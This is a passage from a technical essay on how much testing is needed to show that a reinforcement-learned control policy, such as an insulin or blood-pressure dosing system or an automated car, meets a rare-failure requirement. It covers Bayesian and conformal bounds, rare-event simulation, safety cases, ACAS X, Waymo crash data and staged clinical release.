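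Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around this. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

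The other way is to combine several programs written by separate teams. If two programs each failed once in 30,000 runs, and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same run about once in a billion runs. But different programmers can make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low rates.

Littlewood and Strigini, also writing in 1993, concluded that if an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running equally long again without failing. If a hospital's policy had treated 30,000 patients without a serious failure, at 10,000 a year, there would be about an even chance of at least one in the next three years. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can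 justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, its strictest level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the arithmetic to automated vehicles. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years and involve 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as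 deaths, so a fleet that injured no one could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries after about 4 million miles.

The illustrative requirement is much less demanding than these targets, and a group of large hospitals could collect 30,000 stays in a few years. The objection to such a test is ethical, because a policy that failed once in 1,000 stays would cause about 30 serious failures during the test unless someone stopped it early.

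### Using evidence from before the test

The 3/p rule does not account for anything engineers know before testing begins. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by one of the researchers behind the main reply to RAND, restates this objection. It argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first, and that these precautions justify some confidence before the vehicle has driven a mile.

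Bayesian statistics can combine such confidence with test results. It normally requires a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. No assessor has knowledge that detailed, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version developed by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at most some ambitious goal ε. The method then uses the least favourable prior that agrees with this statement. After n episodes without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

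$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Here the worst prior places all the doubt just above p, because an unacceptable policy is hardest to detect when its failure rate is barely above p. The table applies the formula to the illustrative requirement, with a goal of one failure in a million episodes.

| Prior confidence that the policy meets the goal | Failure-free episodes needed |
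|---|---|
| 10% | 52,000 |
| 50% | 30,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, the assessor has assumed the conclusion. A prior of 90% comes close to that, and it needs strong evidence of its own because it concerns a failure rate 100 times lower than the requirement. For RAND's problem, Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million miles of testing are required with 90% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%, compared with RAND's 275 million. No amount of failure-free testing can support a bound below ε, because the assessor has claimed nothing about lower rates.

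Zhao and colleagues would base the prior largely on safety subsystems that are simple enough to verify, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop without machine learning. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes and expert knowledge of similar systems as sources. Both kinds of knowledge are scarce for a new reinforcement-learned policy on its own, so its developer would probably need a shield or a backup controller to justify the prior.

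Under this method, a single failure greatly increases the testing required. The worst prior then puts the 90% probability on nearly perfect policies, which are extremely unlikely to fail during testing. If the assessor assumes that no policy can fail less than once in 100 million episodes, one failure raises the number of episodes needed from 7,500 to about 100,000, roughly twice what the ordinary rule requires.

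The method also applies to new software versions and new places. Suppose a car has completed the 69 million miles without a death, and its developer updates the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further driving. With 99% certainty it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and with 80% certainty about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the strong prior does not carry over to the new version, only the weaker belief that it is no worse than the old one. A developer who retrains a policy every month would therefore need very good reasons to rely on evidence from earlier versions.

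An assessor may prefer a prediction to a confidence level. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest probability that the next m runs will all succeed, given the assessor's partial prior. With 90% prior confidence in the goal and 7,500 stays without a serious failure, their formula gives about a 96% chance that the next 10,000 stays will also have none. The prior alone would give 89%, so most of the assurance comes from the prior. They also warn that the worst prior for one claim is not the worst for another, so the assessor has to repeat the calculation for each claim.

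They add that small departures from independence can significantly change such results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies this for an automated vehicle whose performance on one mile may depend on the mile before. The vehicle then needs more testing when more failures occur, and even more when they occur in immediate succession.

### Certificates from sampled runs

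The certificates of Prashant and Easwaran, which mark the states from which a policy behaves safely, depend on the same arithmetic. Their theorem comes from earlier work on optimisation with sampled constraints. If k of N runs violate the constraint and the certificate has d adjustable parameters, the violation probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

$$\binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \delta$$

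With no violations and one parameter, the left side is (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>, the probability of N runs without a failure. A thousand failure-free runs therefore support a bound of only 0.0069 at 99.9% confidence, which is 69 times the illustrative requirement of 10<sup>-4</sup>. Meeting that requirement at the same confidence takes about 69,000 runs. Extra parameters loosen the bound because a more flexible certificate can overfit the sample. With ten parameters, the same thousand runs give a bound of 0.0225.

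Prashant and Easwaran used a simplified formula in their experiments. It gives a bound of zero for a clean record and one parameter, which cannot be right, since 1,000 runs could easily miss a failure that happens once in a million. An assessor should use the theorem instead. Prashant and Easwaran report lower and upper bounds of 0.09 and 0.18 for a simulated four-legged robot, and of 0.10 and 0.15 for a cart that balances a pole. Even the lower figures are about 1,000 times the illustrative requirement.

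The final bound depends on the assumption that sampled runs represent deployment. Part of the training method deliberately starts runs that are likely to reach doubtful states, which improves the policy but makes those runs unrepresentative. The bound therefore requires fresh runs with the mix of situations that the policy will meet in use.

A policy that appears to meet its requirement in testing can miss it on a ward with a different mix of patients. Suppose a policy completes 30,000 test stays without a serious failure, 300 of them by patients on dialysis. The failure rate for dialysis patients could still be 1%. On a ward where they make up a tenth of the patients, the overall rate could be one in 1,000, ten times the required one in 10,000.

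### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns a set of past runs into a limit for the next one. Each run gets a score, for example the longest time in a stay that blood pressure was outside its limits. If the next stay is exchangeable with the n earlier ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 stays is equally likely, its score exceeds the highest earlier score with probability at most

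$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

If the highest score in 9,999 stays is 11 minutes, the next stay's score exceeds 11 minutes with probability at most 10<sup>-4</sup>. The hospital counts a serious failure only when the score exceeds 15 minutes, so the policy seems to meet the illustrative requirement with a third of the usual number of runs.

If the hospital wants 95% confidence, 9,999 stays are not enough. The conformal probability is an average over all the sets of 9,999 stays that the hospital might have collected. For the set it actually has, there can be a 37% chance that the true probability of exceeding 11 minutes is above 10<sup>-4</sup>. Reducing this chance to 5% takes 29,956 stays, as before.

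Unlike a count of failures, conformal prediction shows how close the policy came to failing. A highest score of 14.9 minutes would worry the hospital more than one of 11. But the method assumes exchangeability, which is as easily violated as the other sampling assumptions. For example, engineers also use the method to draw safety margins around pedestrians' predicted paths, and a car that keeps a wider distance may cause pedestrians to walk differently from those in the records.

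### Making failures common in a simulator

If a simulated stay takes one second, 30,000 of them take a little over eight hours. Butler and Finelli recognised this exception to their argument. For a system that receives one input a day, with tests that take a tenth of a second each, they calculated an expected test time of 1.3 years even at 10<sup>-9</sup>, compared with more than a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second. A policy that sets a dose every four hours is similarly slow, but its tests need a simulated patient as well as the software, so the result depends on how accurately the simulation represents a real patient.

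Importance sampling saves further runs by making dangerous situations more common and then correcting for it. It uses the same weights as off-policy evaluation, except that the engineers choose the sampling themselves. If situation x has probability f(x) in use and q(x) in the test, the estimated failure rate from n runs is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\ \text{run } i \text{ fails}} \frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

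Suppose the blood pressure sensor freezes in one stay in 1,000, and the policy fails in 10% of those stays, so the failure rate is 10<sup>-4</sup>. A thousand ordinary runs would probably contain no failure. If the simulator freezes the sensor in half of the runs, about 50 runs will fail, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 10<sup>-4</sup>, with a standard error of about 14%. Ordinary simulation would need over 500,000 runs for the same precision.

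Engineers often don't know in advance which situations are dangerous. The cross-entropy method searches for them by running a batch of simulations, keeping the runs that came closest to failure, and then sampling more situations like those. Ding Zhao and colleagues used it in 2017 to test a simulated automated vehicle against cars cutting in front of it, which they modelled on recorded lane changes by human drivers. They reported that the method made estimating the rates of conflicts, crashes and injuries about 2,000 to 20,000 times faster. In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues tested a complete driving system on a simulated highway and reported a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over ordinary simulation.

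In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the cars around a test vehicle to make dangerous manoeuvres at well-chosen moments. They trained only on the critical stretches of driving. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated traffic, and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic. Such speedups are hard to compare between studies, because the baselines differ and the possible gain grows as failures become rarer.

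In 2018, Uesato and colleagues searched for failures in policies trained by reinforcement learning. A well-trained policy fails too rarely for its own failures to guide the search, so they trained a predictor on the failures of weaker versions from earlier in training. They used its predictions to choose the starting situations in which to test the final policy. In simulated driving and with a simulated humanoid, they found failures and estimated failure rates in minutes to hours instead of days. The search is efficient only if the final policy tends to fail in the situations where earlier versions did.

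### When found failures give a failure rate

Some testing methods search for failures without estimating how often they occur. In adaptive stress testing, which researchers have used on aircraft collision-avoidance software, a second learning program controls the surroundings and tries to find the most likely path to a collision. The collisions it finds help engineers improve the system, but 200 of them could all be variants of an event that happens once in a billion flights. Finding none doesn't give a failure rate either, because the search may have been poor.

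Engineers can calculate a failure rate from a search if they know how often each situation occurs in use and how often the search sampled it, and if the search had some chance of sampling every situation that leads to failure. The last condition causes the most trouble. In the frozen-sensor example, about 500 of the 1,000 runs had a working sensor. If none of them failed, up to 0.6% of stays with a working sensor could still end in failure, which is 60 times the illustrative requirement. Showing that these stays meet the requirement takes about 30,000 ordinary runs without a failure. The speed-up of over 500 applies only to failures caused by a frozen sensor, which the engineers had anticipated.

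Multilevel splitting can estimate the rate of a rare failure without anyone identifying its cause. The simulator runs 1,000 stays and saves the state of those in which blood pressure stays outside its limits for 5 minutes, perhaps 10% of them. It starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states and keeps those that reach 8 minutes, then repeats this for 11 and 15 minutes. If 10% of runs advance at each stage, the estimated failure rate is 0.1<sup>4</sup> = 10<sup>-4</sup>. At best, these 4,000 runs give as precise an estimate as about 280,000 ordinary ones. The method works only for failures that develop gradually, so it would probably miss a sudden crash of the pump's software.

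### The gap between simulation and reality

All these estimates are for the simulator. Imagine running each real episode in the simulator too, under the same conditions. A real failure either appears in the simulator or does not, so

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + \Delta$$

where Δ is the probability that the real system fails and the simulated one does not. A million simulated stays without a failure bring the bound on p<sub>sim</sub> down to 3 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. To meet the illustrative requirement, Δ may then be at most 9.7 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. Showing this by comparing real stays with simulated ones takes about 31,000 real stays, slightly more than testing the policy directly.

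Adding simulated runs does not reduce Δ. Zhao and colleagues note that by 2020 Waymo had driven over 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, or about 500 simulated miles for every real one. If a simulator leaves out the glare of a low sun, driving more miles in it will not show how the car handles that glare.

Simulation therefore saves real testing only if engineers have other grounds for trusting the simulator. They can check parts of it separately, such as the model of the brakes or of the drug. They can also allow a margin, for example by assuming that the real failure rate is at most ten times the simulated one. They then need 300,000 simulated stays without a failure, which take three and a half days at one second each. The conclusion now depends on the factor of ten. As with a shield's model, counts of more common events could support it. If the simulator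 predicts 100 near misses and the ward records 130, a factor of ten looks generous, although serious failures could still have causes that near misses do not share.

### What Waymo's crash record can settle

Waymo publishes the largest operational record on this question. According to data released with a Waymo post on 24 September, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of all drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties, on the same types of road. Human crash rates vary within a county, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also raises the injury crash figures for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

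The counts in the table are calculated from the published differences and percentages. The intervals are calculated by assuming that the human rate is known exactly and that the number of Waymo crashes follows a Poisson distribution.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
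| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

Waymo's cars have clearly had far fewer crashes of all three kinds than the average human driver in these places. An error in the adjustment for unreported injuries could not explain the difference, and the other two rows don't use that adjustment. The reductions have also been stable for some types of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%. The figure is still 96% after 271 million miles. For front-to-rear crashes with injuries, the reduction is only 48%.

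The insurance institute's study found a smaller reduction, but it also included crashes in which nobody was hurt. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the drop as 4.06 crashes per million miles to 1.28.

If trips average five miles, 183 injury crashes work out to about one per 300,000 trips. If a serious failure means a crash with an injury, the fleet's overall failure rate is about one-thirtieth of what the illustrative requirement allows.

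The evidence is much weaker for rarer outcomes and smaller groups. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious injuries for both Austin and Atlanta. In Austin, human drivers would have had between three and four such crashes over the same distance, so a count of zero is fairly good evidence of improvement. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would still have a 15% chance of having none. The effect on deaths is still unknown in every city. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical comparison, which agrees with RAND's estimate that even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million miles. The analysis also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles so far, and none of the cities has much snow.

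Injury figures may also make Waymo's cars look safer than they are, because the cars are often empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and the cars never carry a driver who could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injuries. This answers the objection well for injuries in general, but less well for serious ones.

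The figures pool many releases of the software, and few releases drive far enough to be assessed individually. A release would have about three injury crashes over 5 million miles at the average rate. If a faulty update doubled the rate, there would still be a one-in-five chance of four or fewer. The pooled record therefore cannot show that the newest release is as safe as its predecessors, and Waymo relies on a separate review before each release for that.

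The record also covers whole vehicles and the remote staff who advise them in unusual situations, so it does not test a reinforcement learning policy on its own. A developer who put such a policy in charge of the same cars could reuse the human crash rates as a benchmark, but would have to start counting miles from zero.

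## Building the safety case and releasing in stages

A developer may have simulated runs, a proof about a shield and an evaluation on records, each with its own assumptions, but someone must still show that together they support a claim about real patients or passengers. The usual way to do this is with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case breaks a main claim into sub-claims and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. A good one also lists the doubts that would defeat a sub-claim if true.

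### Methods for machine learning

The best-known method for learned components is set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021). AMLAS combines templates for the safety argument with a process that produces the evidence to fill them. The process runs through scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each stage produces part of the argument.

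UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, instead lists the topics that a safety case must address and calls for an independent assessment, but leaves the methods and the tolerable failure rate to the developer. It also has developers attach measurable indicators to claims in the safety case. For example, if the dosing policy's case includes the claim that patients rarely spend more than five minutes outside their blood pressure limits, the hospital counts these episodes. A count above a preset threshold means that the claim is wrong and the case needs repair.

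AMLAS covers supervised learning, where an assessor can inspect a fixed set of examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it as AMLAS-RL. A reinforcement learning program generates its data by acting, so in AMLAS-RL the data stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of datasets. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see. The usual data requirements now apply to the simulator, which has to reproduce the real dynamics and cover the operating conditions.

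The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle. On at least 60% of missions, it must reach its goal before running out of energy. It must also spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and collide on at most 10% of missions.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random missions | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
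| Verifiers, 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checker | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the data stage. This weakness did not show up in random missions but did in a test that only a separate team knew about, which is a good argument for the method.

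The example is less convincing statistically. With 1,000 missions, a measured success rate of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate of about 58%, which is below the required 60%. The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but the tests report only an average of 15.9, so many missions could have exceeded the limit. The printed formula for the success requirement also names the collision state, so read literally, it requires the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the model checker used the intended formula, but assessors should read such formulas as well as the verdict. The collision limit is also 1,000 times the illustrative requirement.

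Imrie and colleagues cite two earlier attempts. The first, from 2018, is a high-level argument that relies on fail-safe transitions and continuous monitoring. The second, from 2024, is a complete safety case for a learned component of a small test car, the Quanser QCar. It applied three AMLAS stages to an existing component, so it could not influence the training.

### A case for the dosing policy

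The hospital's main claim is the illustrative requirement with its conditions stated: with 95% confidence, the dosing system causes a serious failure in at most one stay in 10,000 when used on named wards, for specified kinds of patients, with one frozen version of the policy, shield and backup. The table outlines a safety case for this claim, using invented evidence.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Main doubt |
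|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in 10,000 stays is strict enough | Hazard list, and an estimate that nurses prevent lasting harm in nine of ten serious failures | Nurses stay watchful | They may come to trust the machine |
| The system fails in at most one simulated stay in 100,000 | 369,000 simulated stays without a serious failure | The mix of simulated patients matches the wards | Small groups, such as dialysis patients |
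| The real failure rate is at most ten times the simulated one | Near misses on the ward match the simulator's predictions | Near misses and serious failures have the same causes | Something that the simulator leaves out |
| The shield blocks doses that are too risky | A proof from a model of the patient | The true probabilities lie within the model's intervals | Something that the model leaves out |
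| Conditions stay as they were in the tests | Monthly monitoring | The monitored quantities reveal the changes that matter | A change that nobody measures |

The number of simulated stays depends on how the developer divides the permitted error between the second and third sub-claims. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, their chances of being wrong may add up to at most 5%. If the developer allows 2.5% for each, the simulated test needs 97.5% confidence, which takes 369,000 stays instead of 300,000. The third sub-claim also needs 97.5% confidence, which is much harder to obtain because the sub-claim rests partly on judgement. If the engineers are only 90% sure of the factor of ten, no amount of simulation can bring this argument to 95%.

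The main claim doesn't strictly need the shield's proof, because the shield was already active in the simulated stays. The proof is a second argument in case the first is mistaken, so its value depends on whether the same mistake could invalidate both.

### How one wrong model defeats several pieces of evidence

Suppose the engineers fitted a single model of blood pressure to the hospital's records and used it in both the simulator and the shield. The model omits a second drug that makes patients respond much more strongly to each dose. One patient in 200 receives this drug, and the policy causes a serious failure in 10% of their stays. These patients alone bring the real failure rate to

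$$\frac{1}{200} \times 0.1 = 5 \times 10^{-4}$$

which is five times the limit. The simulator contains no such patients, so all 369,000 simulated stays can end well. The shield's proof remains valid for its model, and the shield lets the doses through. An evaluation on records can mislead in the same direction if the recorded state leaves out the drug.

Suppose an assessor gives each of these three pieces of evidence a 10% chance of being misleading. If the three were independent, the chance that all of them are misleading would be 0.1%. But if 8 of those 10 percentage points come from the shared model, the chance is about 8%, which alone exceeds the 5% that the main claim permits.

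The hospital needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as results from a simulator that another team built from other data, because more runs in the same simulator won't reveal the effect of a drug it omits. A backup that reacts to measured rather than predicted blood pressure would also help, because it steps in whatever the cause of the fall. Engineers can also compare predicted with measured pressure in real patients, separately for each common medication. In 2,000 stays, about ten patients would be taking the omitted drug, which could be enough to reveal a large and consistent error if someone analyzes them as a group.

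### ACAS X, a policy that regulators accepted

The most useful precedent is ACAS X, a family of systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft in the last minute before a possible collision. Its policy comes from an MDP, but a program calculated it from a model instead of learning it by trial and error.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains why the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supported a replacement for TCAS, the older system. TCAS consists of many if-then rules. As traffic grew, it issued more and more unnecessary alerts, and engineers found it hard to predict how changing one rule would affect the rest. With the replacement, designers state what they want and a computer works out the rules.

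For vertical manoeuvres, the state has five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The actions are the advisories. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 of them, plus "clear of conflict". The model assumes that the other aircraft accelerates at random and that the pilot responds after a random delay. A collision carries a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one.

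The program starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards, filling a table with the expected value of every advisory in every state. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes how developers load the finished table onto the aircraft. In flight, the computer averages the entries over the states plausible given the sensor noise, adds penalties, such as one for descending near the ground, and selects the best advisory.

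The costs came from experts and 15 months of adjustment, during which the team alternated between simulating the system and changing it, by hand or with an optimiser, until the balance between collisions and alerts was acceptable. In effect, the team tuned the costs to get a good result and did not have to justify them as measures of harm.

The evidence then came in several layers.

- **Simulation.** Collisions between airliners now occur about once in 650 million flight hours, so no flight test could measure an improvement. The team simulated encounters instead, using models that researchers had built from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.
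- **A search for failures.** Engineers also used adaptive stress testing, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that understanding the remaining risk of a near collision was important for certification.
- **Formal analysis.** In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues proved under which conditions an advisory keeps two aircraft apart, then compared the result with the version of ACAS X under development. They found cases in which the system's advice conflicted with their theorem. The 2021 work extended the proofs to an intruder that makes its own decisions.
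- **Flight tests.** The team flew 279 scripted encounters. Even if all of them ended safely, that supports a bound of only about 1% per encounter, and the team never meant them as proof of safety. They served to check the simulators and to gather pilots' reactions. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations across the United States followed and led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software.

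The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018. The standard for the airliner version, now DO-385A, contains the logic as computer code, and an FAA order, TSO-C219, specifies how to build compliant equipment. Installation still needs approval for each type of aircraft. Once in service, the system broadcasts every advisory by radio, and regulators and researchers collect the broadcasts to look for problems.

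### What a deep network lacks

This approval was possible partly because the designers computed the table with a very simple model of the other aircraft and tested it with much richer models built from radar data. The tests could therefore reveal a mistake in the design model, unlike in the hospital example, where design and testing shared a model that omitted a drug.

Engineers can also inspect the table. With five variables, they can plot the chosen advisory for a whole range of situations. Katz and colleagues' plot of a simplified version includes a region where the policy gives no advisory although a collision is imminent, because neither climbing nor descending would help by then. An engineer can confirm this from the stored values and can recompute any entry from the model and the costs. If a deep network gave no advisory in the same region, the output could be correct for the same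 reason or could be an error, and its weights would not show which. Katz and colleagues consider approaches such as deep reinforcement learning "often brittle" and in need of careful tuning. Developers have compressed ACAS X tables into small networks, but they can still compare those networks with the original tables.

The system's role is also part of the precedent. ACAS X advises a pilot, and it acts only when air traffic control and other precautions have already failed. Its developers could also compare it with its predecessor, TCAS, which in simulations reduced collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and about 62 when both did and their pilots complied. A developer could reproduce much of this for a deep network by giving it an advisory role, testing it in an independently built simulator and comparing it with an established method.

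But hospitals have no equivalent of the radar tracks, because a patient's recorded response to a drug also reflects the doctors' reasons for giving it.

### Four stages of release

Trust in a dosing policy can grow in steps, as it did with ACAS X. The thresholds below are illustrative, and clinicians, statisticians and the regulator would need to agree on them.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Stop and investigate if | Monitoring for distribution shift |
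|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the policy computes doses that no one at the bedside sees | Frozen software that has passed the checks on records and the simulated test | The policy proposes a dose beyond the hard limits, or the model's predictions are clearly off for a group of patients | Types of patients, missing measurements, sensor faults |
| Advice: a clinician sees the dose and decides | 3,000 silent stays in which reviewers found no dangerous dose | Reviewers judge any recommendation dangerous, whether or not the clinician followed it | How often clinicians override the advice, by ward and type of patient |
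| Limited autonomy: the policy controls the pump within a narrow dose range, for selected patients | 3,000 stays in which clinicians followed the advice, with no serious failure | One serious failure occurs, or near misses exceed a preset number | Near misses, shield interventions and takeovers by the backup |
| Wider use: more patients and hospitals | 30,000 stays with no serious failure | The same events occur, counted for each hospital | The same quantities, for each hospital |

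Silent running costs little and is harmless, but it cannot measure the failure rate, because once a clinician gives a dose other than the policy's, the patient's later condition results from the clinician's choice. It is good at finding mundane faults that no record or simulator contains, such as measurements that arrive ten minutes late or a ward that enters weight in pounds.

When the policy only gives advice, outcomes depend on both the clinician and the policy. Clinicians probably follow the policy more readily in easy cases, so 3,000 stays in which they followed it could include few hard cases. Before letting the policy control a pump, the hospital should check that the sickest patients appear among those stays in realistic numbers. It should also be cautious about a falling override rate, which can mean that the advice has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it.

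During limited autonomy, the hospital can control how much harm a bad policy could do by choosing the size of each batch of patients. After n stays without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the next batch has n/3 stays, then even a policy at that bound would cause only one serious failure in it on average:

$$\frac{n}{3} \times \frac{3}{n} = 1$$

Each clean batch therefore raises the total by a third. If the total starts at 3,000 stays, the first batch has 1,000 stays, the second has 1,333, and so on. The total reaches about 30,000 after eight clean batches. This assumes that the first 3,000 stays were comparable.

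Stopping at the first failure protects patients well. A policy that fails once in 1,000 stays causes one failure under this rule instead of about 30, and it has a 10% chance of getting through the first two batches. But like the shortest fixed test, the rule will stop almost half of the policies whose true failure rate is one in 50,000. The plan should therefore specify what happens after a pause, including how many further stays the hospital will require if it finds no fault to correct.

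### Noticing that conditions have changed

Serious failures are too rare to give early warning that a policy is getting worse. If a policy's serious failure rate were exactly at the limit, a hospital with 10,000 stays a year would see one such failure a year. If the rate doubled, the hospital could easily take years to notice. More frequent events give faster warning. If blood pressure is normally outside its limits for at least five minutes in 10% of stays, that is about 83 stays a month. An alarm set at 110 such stays a month would sound by chance in less than one month in 300. If the share rose to 15%, the alarm would have a more than 90% chance of sounding within a month.

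A hospital can detect some changes before they harm any patient. If 1% of patients in the tests were on dialysis, the hospital could pause deployment when at least 5 of the last 100 patients are. Any given group of 100 patients would trigger a pause 0.3% of the time if the share is still 1%, and 98% of the time if it has risen to 10%. Counting patient types would not reveal that a new supplier's drug is slightly stronger, so the hospital also has to keep comparing patients' predicted and measured responses.

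### Trials with patients

Only a randomised trial can show whether a policy makes patients better off on average, because chance then decides who is treated under it. Most treatment policies have not yet been tested this way. One example is Mount Sinai's GLUCOSE, which recommends insulin doses after heart surgery. According to Mount Sinai's *AI-Driven Model Supports Safer and More Precise Blood Sugar Management*, it matched or outperformed experienced clinicians at keeping blood sugar within a safe range, but the comparison used past records, and clinical trials are still a future step. The model also has no data on nutrition. This could distort the comparison, because feeding raises blood sugar and prompts clinicians to give more insulin. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a review, lists insulin, blood thinners, chemotherapy and anaesthesia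 among the possible uses of reinforcement learning, and calls for prospective validation before deployment.

Guangyu Wang and colleagues went further in 2023 with a policy that adjusts insulin for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They tested it in stages, from simulation to the ward, where they treated 16 patients. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The trial had no control group, so some of that fall could have happened under ordinary hospital care. Even if none of the 16 had a serious failure, the true rate of such failures could still be 17%.

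At least one learned treatment policy has completed a randomised trial, though it chose therapy sessions rather than drugs. In 2022, Piette and colleagues reported on 278 patients with chronic back pain in the US veterans' health system. One group had ten weekly 45-minute telephone sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. For the other, a reinforcement learning program used daily reports of pain and step counts to decide each week whether a patient would get a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call or recorded feedback. After three months, the second group was doing no worse and had used less than half the therapist time.

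This is strong evidence for that program and shows that a learned policy can be tested in an ordinary trial. The safety risk was low, however, because a bad decision meant a shorter phone call. A trial of a dosing policy would be harder to run, because doctors who see its advice for some patients may start to treat the others in the same way, which would hide its effect. The hospital could avoid this by randomising whole wards, but would then need more patients.

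Even a large trial cannot show that the policy meets the illustrative requirement. If 5,000 patients are treated under the policy without a serious failure, the upper bound on the rate of serious failures is still 6 in 10,000. A trial belongs in the safety case as evidence of benefit, alongside the longer count of patient stays from staged release.

### Retraining and planned changes

Retraining can change the policy's doses for any patient, so the count of failure-free stays starts again from zero. At 10,000 stays a year, counting 30,000 takes three years, so a developer who retrains every month never completes the count.

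The FDA's predetermined change control plans address the regulatory part of this problem by letting a manufacturer make agreed changes without a new application each time. Each plan describes the intended modifications, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. For the dosing policy, a plan might allow yearly retraining on new records from the same wards, name the test data and pass marks, and require the hospital to keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

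A plan saves an application, but the evidence that an update is safe still has to come from somewhere. Part of it can come from silent running. The hospital runs the new version unseen beside the old one and counts the stays in which the two ever choose different doses. Here silent running has no blind spot, because up to the first difference, both versions face the same patient in the same condition. The new failure rate can then exceed the old one by at most

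$$P(\text{the doses differ}) \times P(\text{serious failure} \mid \text{the doses differ})$$

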